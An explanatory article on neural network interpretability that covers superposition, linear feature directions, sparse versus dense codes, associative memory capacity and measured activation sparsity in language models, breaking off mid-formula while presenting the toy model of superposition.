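# How many concepts a hidden layer can hold: sparsity, representational capacity and the dimension of activation manifolds

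## Hidden layers, features and the question of how much fits

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, does arithmetic on them and passes on a new list. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Engineers fix their size before training, and in many language models it is a few thousand numbers. Yet a language model can distinguish and write about far more than a few thousand things, including towns, diseases, chess openings, tones of voice and kinds of software bugs. A central question in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, is how so many concepts can share so few numbers.

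A very small layer might produce only two numbers, such as (2.6, 0.8) for a sentence about a contented cat. This list is the layer's activation vector for that sentence, and its length, written *m*, is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. Other sentences give other pairs of numbers, so every activation vector can be drawn on a flat sheet of paper as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

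Real layers have thousands of dimensions, too many to draw. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that this vector is 4,096 numbers wide in one model with 7 billion parameters but only 2,880 in a model with 120 billion, so a bigger network need not have wider layers. Each transformer layer also contains a wider stage, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is 28,672 numbers wide in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

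Each number in the MLP is the output of one neuron. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. On the sheet of paper, the first neuron is the horizontal axis and the second is the vertical one. Because the nonlinear function acts on each axis separately, those axes differ from all other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. A table of word vectors has no such function, so one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's output.

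### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "in French" or "mentions a dog". A concept is a feature that a person could name. These definitions are loose, and no precise ones are universally accepted. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and wrote with one in mind, that features are roughly what the neurons of a sufficiently large network would respond to. They said it was probably too early to commit to a definition.

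The tidiest arrangement would give each feature a neuron of its own. A more general one gives each feature a direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), both arrows of length 1. A sentence with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 then produces 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), the activation vector from before. With *n* features, the rule is

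h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Σ fᵢwᵢ

where h is the activation vector, fᵢ is the value of feature *i* (zero when the feature is absent) and wᵢ is its feature direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that hidden layers work like this, at least approximately. Only the last step has to be linear. Working out from a photograph whether there is a cat in it can take as much nonlinear computation as the network has to offer.

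According to *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026), a language model's vector for "Paris" might be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, with nothing from baseball. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this additivity directly in an image model. They added the model's activation vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum closely matched the vector for a picture of both. The match also held for photographs of a real dog and a real cat, and over ten such examples it was well above the baseline. The same sums done on raw pixels showed no such effect, so the additivity comes from the network, not from the images.

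Ten pairs of pictures do not establish a general law, and the strongest form of that law is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Several studies have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute. The survey illustrates this with a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear readouts distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when researchers looked for "my disc" and "your disc" instead. The model had represented the board linearly all along, under a description that the first attempt had not used. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has to name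 the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A count of linear features surely has to name them too.

### When directions overlap

Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, or equivalently when their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is zero. A space with *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* mutually orthogonal directions. If a weighted sum of such directions equals zero, its dot product with any one of them is also zero. All the other terms vanish from that dot product, leaving the direction's own weight times its squared length, so the weight must be zero. Therefore, none of the directions is a combination of the rest, and *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* vectors with that property.

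With *n* no greater than *m*, then, every feature can have a right angle to every other. With more features than dimensions, at least two directions must overlap. The obvious way to read a feature is to take the dot product of h with the feature's own direction, and for directions of length 1 this gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summing over all the other features *j*.

The second term is interference. In the cat example, the two directions have a dot product of 0.6. Reading along "cat" gives 2.6 when the true value is 2, because "happy" adds 0.6. Reading along "happy" gives 2.2 when the true value is 1. If the cat were absent, the reading for "happy" would be exactly right. Interference comes only from features that are active on the same input, so it matters a great deal how many are active at once.

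Interference can also help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 frequent words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", usually correctly. Treating interference as pure noise works for features that are rare and unrelated, but many features of text are related.

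### Reading a feature back

A decoder is any procedure that recovers feature values from the activation vector. A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of h, perhaps plus a constant, and its weights need not match the feature's own direction. For "cat", the weights (1, −0.75) give 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. For "happy", the weights (0, 1.25) give 1. Both readings are now exact, although the two features still overlap, because each set of weights is orthogonal to the *other* feature's direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use a cat and a happy feature to make this point in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, and they draw a distinction that much earlier work had blurred. A layer can store features linearly, as a sum of directions, even when no linear decoder can recover them.

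That gap opens once features outnumber dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a long survey of the theory, put three features on the sheet of paper at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first is active, with value 1, the readings along the three feature directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. The same works when only the second or only the third feature is active.

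No linear decoder can do this. If one read an empty input as all zeros and each feature correctly on its own, it would also have to read every sum of features correctly, including the input where all three are active with value 1. But the three arrows cancel on that input, so its activation vector is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, so the ReLU decoder also gets the second one wrong. Its nonlinearity lets it read a single active feature exactly, but it makes errors when several are active.

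Shi and colleagues store two yes-or-no features in opposite directions along a single dimension. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, a ReLU decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition is often shorthand for "more features than dimensions". Prieto and colleagues give a stricter definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's direction, and a single decoder must recover all the features to within a stated error. The second condition matters because any number of directions fit in a plane, but they store nothing useful if the feature values can't be recovered. By this definition, the cat and happy features are in superposition even though there are only two of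 them in two dimensions, and a linear decoder can recover them. The interesting case, and the usual one in what follows, has more features than dimensions (*n* > *m*).

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, which is easier to observe. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as a neuron in an early image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this first led researchers to suspect superposition, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. If two features lie exactly along the two neuron axes, rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at a right angle, with a dot product of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so reading along them gives no interference. Rotating the axes back would make each neuron respond to only one feature again.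 As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out, no such rotation exists when there are more features than dimensions.

The evidence from neurons has also shifted recently. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model InceptionV1, and blames faults in its architecture and weak tools for studying it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in a recent language model have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output. They found one that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it seem to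 have unrelated roles, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

These findings weaken the old inference from messy neurons to superposition, but they do not show that superposition is absent. The neurons of an MLP usually outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they write to, so their output directions could not all be orthogonal there even if each neuron had a single function.

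### Sparse autoencoders and manifolds

The feature directions are known in a toy example, but in a trained network they have to be estimated, most commonly with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines an SAE as follows. One set of weights and a ReLU turn an activation vector into a much longer list of coefficients, and a second set of weights, the dictionary, holds one direction for each coefficient. Training adjusts both sets so that the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, comes close to the original vector while only a few coefficients are nonzero. The directions are then candidates for features, though researchers dispute how good they are, and the dictionary may be far from complete. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described an SAE with 13 million features that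 had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model under study also contained information about small coffee shops there.

Some concepts look more like manifolds than single directions. A manifold is, roughly, a curve or a smooth surface, or its counterpart in more dimensions. A circle drawn in three-dimensional space is one-dimensional because one number, the angle, fixes a position on it, but it takes two straight axes to contain it. A coil spring is also one-dimensional but needs all three axes. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move along it, and its linear dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain it. Researchers estimate the two with quite different methods.

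Bhalla and colleagues found curved shapes of this kind in a Llama model for ages, temperatures, days and colours, though they concede that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Such a curve doesn't necessarily contradict the whole linear representation hypothesis. Olah argues that the deeper part of the hypothesis is that features add together and scale in strength, and that a many-valued feature can do both without being a single direction. Such features are hard to count, however, because a circle for the days of the week could be one concept or seven, and its dimension would be the same either way.

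The example of three features in a plane shows that how much a layer can hold depends on more than its width, because the same three directions work on some inputs and fail on others. What else determines how many concepts fit in *m* dimensions? Can we infer that number from the shape of the activations, which anyone with access to the network can measure?

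## What sparsity means, and what local, sparse and dense codes can express

A layer's capacity depends on its width and on how many features are active at once, since only active features interfere with one another. Having few active at once is usually called sparsity. Researchers also use the word for several other properties of a network, most of them much easier to measure, so it is easy to mistakenly quote a figure for one property in an argument about another.

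### Features, neurons, weights and codes

Feature sparsity means that each feature is absent from most inputs. If each of *n* features is active with probability *p*, then on average *k* = *np* of them are active on one input. A million features with *p* = 0.0001 give *k* = 100. Real features differ a lot in how common they are ("in English" is active far more often than "mentions a bassoon"), so the single *p* used in much of the theory is a simplification.

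Neuron sparsity means that few of a layer's neurons are active (nonzero) on a given input. The share that are active is the coding level, *f*, which is unrelated to the feature values fᵢ.

A layer can represent sparse features even when all its neurons are active. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) analysed memories in which each symbol, such as one of the 26 letters or the space, gets a random vector of perhaps 10,000 numbers. Suppose every entry is +1 or −1, and the layer adds up the vectors for three letters. Each neuron then holds a sum of three odd numbers, which can be ±1 or ±3 but never zero. The coding level is therefore 100%, although only three of the 27 features are present. Dividing the dot product of the sum and a letter's vector by 10,000 gives a value close to 1 if the letter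 is present and close to 0 if it is absent, with a typical error below 0.02. Frady and colleagues calculated that such memories can hold about half a bit of information per neuron, and a network that learned its vectors did no better than one with random vectors.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose each of a hundred neurons responds to a different subject, but only in English text. Each neuron is active on a small share of inputs, but their sum indicates fairly well whether the text is in English, which may be true of most inputs. So we can't infer *p* or *k* from the coding level.

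A network has sparse weights when most of its connections are zero for every input. This does not limit how often a neuron is active. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes one neuron from such a model. The input to its activation function averages −2.0, but rises to nearly +4 on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and falls to about −7 on "is" and "are". The function, GELU, is a smooth variant of ReLU that turns −2 into about −0.05, so the neuron's output is near zero on a typical word. This results from the low average input, not from the sparse weights. A neuron with equally few connections and an average input of +2 would be active nearly all the time.

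Finally, sparsity can describe an SAE's code, its list of coefficients for one activation vector. The researcher chooses how strictly training limits the number of nonzero coefficients, so that number depends on this choice as well as on the layer.

### Counting patterns

Neuroscientists classify codes by how many neurons are active for each item. In a local code, each item has its own neuron. In a sparse code, only a few neurons are active for any item, and in a dense code, about half are.

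Ten neurons, each either on or off, are enough to compare local, sparse and dense codes. If exactly one neuron is active, there are 10 possible patterns. If exactly three are active, there are 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120, and if exactly five are active, there are 252. If any number can be active, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a layer of any width, if the number of active neurons is fixed, the number of patterns is largest when half of the neurons are active.

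Sparsity reduces the number of patterns a layer can form, but this hardly matters in a layer of realistic size. With 41 of 4,096 neurons active, a coding level of 1%, there are more than 10⁹⁸ possible patterns, far more than any network could use. Any limit on how many concepts a layer can express must therefore come from something other than a shortage of patterns.

### Showing two items at once

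The count was for a layer that shows one item at a time, but a sentence can mention both a cat and a dog. The simplest way to show two items is to turn on every neuron that either item would turn on.

The local code handles this perfectly, because each subset of its ten items produces a different pattern. It therefore uses all 1,024 patterns to represent sets of items, while the unrestricted dense code uses them to represent 1,024 separate items.

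That dense code cannot reliably show two items together. If one item turns on the first two neurons and another turns on the next two, showing both turns on the first four, which is already the pattern for a third item. Allowing only patterns with five active neurons prevents a pair from being mistaken for a single item, because two different items together always turn on more than five. But a worse confusion remains, because any two items with no neuron in common turn on all ten, so 126 different pairs produce the same pattern.

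Sparse codes lie between local and dense codes. With all 120 three-neuron patterns in use, two items with no neuron in common turn on six neurons, which could come from only 10 different pairs of items. We can remove this ambiguity by using fewer patterns, chosen so that any two share at most one neuron. Two items shown together then cover at most two of the three neurons belonging to any other item, so a decoder can treat an item as present if all three of its neurons are on. Each neuron can belong to at most four such patterns, because each pattern pairs it with two of the nine other neurons and no partner can repeat. That gives an upper limit of 10 × 4 / 3, which rounds down to 13 patterns, and a set of 13 does exist.

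With ten neurons, this code can represent thirteen items, only three more than a local code. The advantage grows quickly with width. A hundred neurons have room for 1,633 such patterns, compared with 100 items in a local code. Correct decoding is guaranteed only for up to two items at a time, because three items can together cover all three neurons of a fourth, which the decoder would then wrongly report. A layer can thus represent more items than it has neurons, provided that few of them appear together. Real layers have graded values and can do better, but similar limits apply to what they can store and read back.

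Sparse codes seem to help networks keep patterns apart. In *Only Sparsity Based Loss Function for Learning Representations*, Bakaraju and Konda (2019) divided the surface of a sphere into patches, gave each patch one of ten labels at random, and trained a network with one hidden layer to label 5,000 points. The hidden layer became sparser as the number of patches increased. They attribute this to overlap between activity patterns. Two random patterns with coding level *f* share, on average, a fraction *f* of their active neurons, so with many patterns and few neurons, the easy way to reduce overlap is to reduce *f*. This was a toy problem with three-dimensional inputs, and neurons can become sparse for other reasons.

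### The paradox of associative memory

An associative memory is a network that stores pairs of patterns in its connections and, when given one pattern of a pair, produces the other. It stores more pairs when the patterns are sparse than when half the units are active, even though half activity allows the most distinct patterns. The number of possible patterns is therefore not what limits its storage.

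Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described a simple memory for pairs of patterns in 1969. All connections are initially off. To store a pair, the memory switches on each connection from an active input neuron to an active output neuron. To recall, it activates every output neuron whose connections from the active inputs are all on. If half of the neurons are active in each pattern, one pair switches on a quarter of the connections, and ten random pairs switch on about 94%. Soon every output neuron responds to every input pattern. If 3% of the neurons are active, one pair switches on only 0.09% of the connections, and it takes about 770 random pairs to switch on half of them.

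Even then, recall works well. If 30 of 1,000 input neurons are active, an output neuron turns on by mistake only when all 30 of its connections from those inputs happen to be live, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. Patterns can also be too sparse for this memory. With only three active inputs, the chance of such a mistake would be one in eight.

In 1988 Tsodyks and Feigelman found a similar gain in networks whose connections have graded strengths. The number of patterns such a network can store per neuron grows roughly as 1/(*f* ln(1/*f*)) as the coding level *f* falls.

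Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding*, proved a sharp version of the result. Their network has *m* input neurons with dense random activity. Each output neuron is on when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, and each is supposed to be on with probability *f* in any given memory. Write *S* for the number of input–output pairs. For large networks, suitable weights almost certainly exist if

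2*S f* ln(*S*/*m*) < *m*

and almost certainly do not exist once the left side is larger than *m* by any fixed percentage. The number of output neurons hardly matters.

The proof also explains the paradox. Each output neuron draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs, and all the inputs that should activate it must lie on one side. Counting patterns leaves out that constraint. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that if a neuron should be on for a random half of the inputs, such a boundary usually exists only up to about two memories per input neuron. But if the inputs are corners of a cube and the neuron should be on for just one, a flat boundary can always separate that corner from the others, however many there are. The fewer inputs a neuron must respond to, the easier it is to separate them from the rest.

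To store ten memories per input neuron, the coding level *f* can be at most 1/(20 ln 10), or about 2.2%. By the same formula, lowering *f* to 1% raises the limit to about 17.5 memories per input neuron, and lowering it to 0.1% raises the limit to about 107. For very small *f*, ln(*S*/*m*) is close to ln(1/*f*), so *S*/*m* grows roughly as 1/(2*f* ln(1/*f*)), consistent with the 1988 result.

But each sparse pattern contains less information than a dense one. A neuron that is on half of the time conveys one bit, while one that is on 1% of the time conveys 0.081 bits on average, and one that is on 0.1% of the time conveys 0.011. Multiplying these values by the number of memories per input neuron gives the information stored per connection, which is about 2 bits at half activity, 1.4 bits at 1% and 1.2 bits at 0.1%. At 0.1% activity, the memory therefore stores over fifty times as many patterns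 as at half activity, but somewhat less information in total.

Brains often combine a wide layer with sparse activity. Baldi and Vershynin give the example of smell in the fly, where an odour activates 59% of the neurons at one stage but only 6% of the roughly 2,500 cells at the next. The capacity formula may not carry over to the question of how many concepts fit in a layer, because *S* counts associations stored in the connections, whereas *n* counts features that can appear in an activation vector. The two problems are still mathematically related, since the proof relies on a theorem about random many-sided shapes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements.

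### Composition and superposition

The discussion so far has treated items as unrelated. Real items share parts, which gives a network a different way to save neurons. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) explains the difference with coloured shapes, an example that originated with the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a red circle by turning on the "red" and "circle" neurons. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, which can be assigned to the coloured shapes in any order.

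Olah argues that the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes use two different strategies, rather than being successive steps along one scale from the local 16-neuron code to a distributed one. The eight-neuron code uses composition, building each item from features shared with other items. The four-neuron code treats the 16 combinations as separate items, as the 16-neuron code does, but uses fewer neurons through superposition, in which unrelated items share neurons.

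The codes differ in what they can express. Suppose a red circle and a blue square appear together. The local code turns on two neurons, which identify the objects unambiguously. The compositional code turns on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", the same neurons it would turn on for a blue circle and a red square. In the dense code, the combined pattern may be the same as the pattern for another coloured shape.

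Local and compositional codes also differ in what the next layer can compute. Suppose a neuron there should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. With a local code, it needs only two positive weights. No single neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can do this with a compositional code. The sums for the two wanted items have the same total as the sums for the two unwanted items, because each pair uses the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once. The wanted sums therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the unwanted ones are both below it. But a compositional code is easier to extend. A fifth colour takes one new neuron, where the local code would need four, and it works immediately with every shape.

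The example also shows that the number of features depends on what counts as one. A linear decoder can read "red" from the local code by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red things. Olah nevertheless thinks that such a layer should not count as having a "red" feature, because it only has features for combinations of colour and shape. By that standard it has 16 features. Counting everything that a linear decoder can read would add the four colours, the four shapes and probably more.

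Composition and superposition trade off against each other, because a layer that lets features combine more freely can represent fewer of them. A layer of *m* on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If *n* features can appear in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If only one feature appears at a time, *n* can be as large as 2ᵐ, though reading the features back then takes a nonlinear decoder. Features that combine only a few at a time fall in between. With 1,000 features and at most three active, there are about 167 million combinations, and 28 neurons have enough patterns to represent each one uniquely. With no limit on the combinations, the same 1,000 features would need 1,000 neurons. These counts give only a minimum width, because a practical decoder may need many more neurons.

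When features are sparse, so that few are active at once, most combinations never occur and their patterns can represent other features. A network can therefore mix the two strategies. In another of Thorpe's codes, green turns on neurons A and B, and square turns on D and E. Colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes, but the code can still represent any colour with any shape. The sharing causes few problems because an object is seldom two colours at once.

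Much of the current dispute about polysemantic neurons concerns which strategy trained networks rely on. If a neuron's several roles come from superposition, they should be an arbitrary mixture, grouped together because they do not interfere with each other. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures are not arbitrary. After ordinary improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, with the same size and training data, Cammarata counts 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer as easy to interpret, where previously almost none were. The result is striking for neurons in an image model, but it is much weaker evidence about a language model's residual stream, where features need not line up with neurons.

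### How sparse the neurons of trained models are

The best-known measurement of neuron sparsity in transformers comes from *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022). The models studied use ReLU in their MLPs, so a neuron clearly counts as active when its output is greater than zero. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP, an average of 3.0%, or about 90 neurons, were active on a given input. In a vision transformer the figure was 6.3%. Before training, about half of the neurons were active, as expected with random weights.

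The low figure was not explained by dead neurons, which never activate. Li and colleagues tracked every neuron in one T5 layer over 409,600 tokens (words or pieces of words). Every neuron was active at some point, although 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time. Making the MLPs wider lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised the number of them.

This sparsity need not reflect sparse concepts in the data. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on images with random labels, on images made of random pixels, and on an endless supply of random images with random labels. Activations became sparse in all three cases. When every label was random, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they showed in a simplified model that the earliest training steps push activations down.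 A low coding level can therefore arise where there are no meaningful concepts to represent, so it cannot serve as an estimate of *k*.

Some current models still produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of MLP activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a model that squares the output of a ReLU. In a much smaller model with the same activation function, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Adding a penalty for large activations to the training objective can raise it further. The models in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) were trained this way and have fewer than 30 nonzero neurons per layer on average. The first two layers are the least active, and activity peaks in the first half of the network.

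Most current language models use smooth functions instead, commonly in a design called SwiGLU. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *u* and *g*, and outputs *u* × SiLU(*g*), where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). For *g* = −5, SiLU gives about −0.03, which is small but not zero. Practically every neuron is therefore active on every input by the definition used for ReLU models. Researchers instead measure activity by setting the weakest activations to zero and seeing how many they can remove before the model's performance drops by more than an amount they choose.

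Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured what share of neuron activations they could remove before a model lost more than 1% of its accuracy, averaged over nine standard tests. They could remove 52% in Llama 3.1 8B, 66% in Qwen2.5 32B and 74% in Gemma 3 27B. They could generally remove more from larger models, and could remove 84% in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. The share also varied between tests, so it depends on the task as well as the model.

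In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) judged sparsity by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Keeping only the largest 30% of neuron activations raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. In the layer whose values they plotted, the activations formed a single sharp peak around zero. Such a distribution has no gap between active and inactive neurons, so any threshold between them is a matter of choice.

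Tigges and colleagues report a much lower share. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss, another measure of prediction error, rose by 2.9%. This model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. The 7.8% that remained is a share of the neurons in the chosen experts, after the router had already excluded most of the layer. It also leaves out an expert that every token uses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) includes that expert and reports that about 18% of the active experts' neurons remained under the same rule.

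A 2.9% rise in loss is also a looser limit than a 3% rise in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so for a model with a loss of 2.5, a 2.9% rise in loss raises perplexity by about 7.5%.

inneratom-ai applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the largest model that comes to some 4,600 neurons per layer, all writing into a residual stream only 5,376 numbers wide. Whether one describes large models as sparser or as busier depends on whether one quotes the percentage or the count.

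A ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, but smooth activation functions let some negative values through. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) disputes the common assumption that negative inputs to these smooth functions do nothing. It identifies a group of neurons in Llama and Pythia models whose inputs have an unusual, mostly negative distribution. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that neurons have most of their influence at both extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. A count of positive activations would therefore miss part of what the neurons do.

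Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. A circuit is a small set of components that is enough to produce a behaviour when everything else stays at its average value. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP's output vector, even though that output is a weighted sum of what the neurons produce. With a better method of ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough, which made the neuron circuits about as sparse as those made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons do better because they form a privileged basis and the output's entries do not. The residual stream has no privileged basis either, so the number of its entries near zero depends on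 an arbitrary choice of axes.

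## How a layer's dimensions are shared out among features

Representational real estate is an informal name for the share of a layer's limited dimensions that a feature takes up. Features have fully separate shares only when their directions are all at right angles to each other. When directions overlap, the features share some of the same space and interfere with each other. A feature's direction can involve every neuron in the layer, so we can't measure its share by counting active neurons. We have to calculate it from the directions themselves, and the arithmetic is simplest in a layer with a single dimension.

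### Two features in one dimension

Suppose such a layer has to represent two features, each independently on (1) with probability *p* and off (0) otherwise. One option is to store only the first feature, so that h = f₁, and always read the second as 0. The squared error is then 1 when the second feature is on and 0 otherwise, so its average is *p*.

The alternative is to store both in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and to read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct if only one feature is on, when h is 1 or −1, or if neither is on, when h is 0. If both are on, they cancel, and the decoder wrongly reads both as off. This happens with probability *p*² and gives an error of 1 for each feature, so the average error is 2*p*². Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, point out that 2*p*² is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.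 At *p* = 0.01, dropping a feature gives an average error of 0.01, fifty times the 0.0002 from sharing. Sharing does better for sparse features because it causes errors only when both are on, and as *p* falls, this becomes rare much faster than a single feature being on.

The threshold of one half depends on the decoders. If the scheme that drops the second feature outputs that feature's average value, *p*, instead of 0, its error falls to *p*(1 − *p*), and sharing has the lower error only when *p* is below one third. If the decoder for the shared code also outputs the best estimate when h = 0, sharing has the lower error at every *p* except one half, where the errors are equal. In all these versions, sharing has a much lower error when features are rare.

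It has no such advantage with a linear decoder, which explains at most half of each feature's variance because h mixes the two features equally. The ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of that variance, which falls from 89% at *p* = 0.1 to 57% at *p* = 0.3.

The triangle of three features at 120 degrees in a plane works on the same principle. If the features are on-off, a ReLU decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, but it recovers two active features at only half strength, and it misses all three when they are active together because they cancel. The average error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The same plane could hold two of the features as an opposite pair on one axis and the third alone on the other, with an average error of 2*p*². The triangle has the lower error only when *p* is below one third, so the best way to divide the same space among the same features depends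 on how often they are active.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see which arrangements emerge without anyone designing them. They generated the data themselves, so they knew what the true features were. Each input is a list of *n* independent feature values, each of which is 0 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

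The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, h = Σ fᵢwᵢ, and then reads each feature back as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where bᵢ is a learned constant. A network that reconstructs its own input like this is an autoencoder, and this one is "tied" because the same direction wᵢ both writes the feature and reads it. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the loss, which is the average over inputs of

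Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, a weight that the researchers choose.

Without the final ReLU, the best network of this kind stores the *m* most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues tested this with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network kept the top five. As the features became sparser, it stored more, at first by placing some of the less important ones in opposite pairs. The most important features were the last to share their dimensions.

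The loss has two competing parts. When features are very sparse, almost every nonzero input has just one active feature. On such an input, lengthening the feature's direction towards length 1 brings its reading closer to the true value. Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. But any overlap with other directions can cause interference, meaning false readings for absent features. The ReLU removes negative false readings, so directions more than 90 degrees apart add no penalty on these inputs. A negative constant bᵢ also removes small positive false readings. It weakens the true readings too, and training lengthens the directions to compensate.

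A network can drop a feature, store it in a shared dimension or give it a dimension of its own. To find when each happens, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, varied *p* from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the more important one, but sparse features of similar importance shared the dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp and agreed with a direct calculation of the loss for each arrangement.

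Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, without the constants bᵢ, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He found another outcome, which he called the "confused feature" regime, where both features are important and often active, and both directions can settle near 0.71 with the same sign. The network then outputs the average of the two features in place of each one. He also found that one of the transitions is smooth, which explains a blurred patch in the map.

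### A formula for a feature's share

Other arrangements appear when there are more features. Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features to a layer with 30 dimensions and varied *p*. The length of a feature's direction ends up near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it does not, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. Dividing 30 by this count gives the average number of dimensions per feature. As features became sparser, this average fell from 1 but stayed at one half over a wide range of *p*, because the features had formed opposite pairs. At half a dimension per feature, 30 dimensions hold about 60 features, so the network left around 340 of the 400 unrepresented.

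To find the share of a single feature, they defined its feature dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

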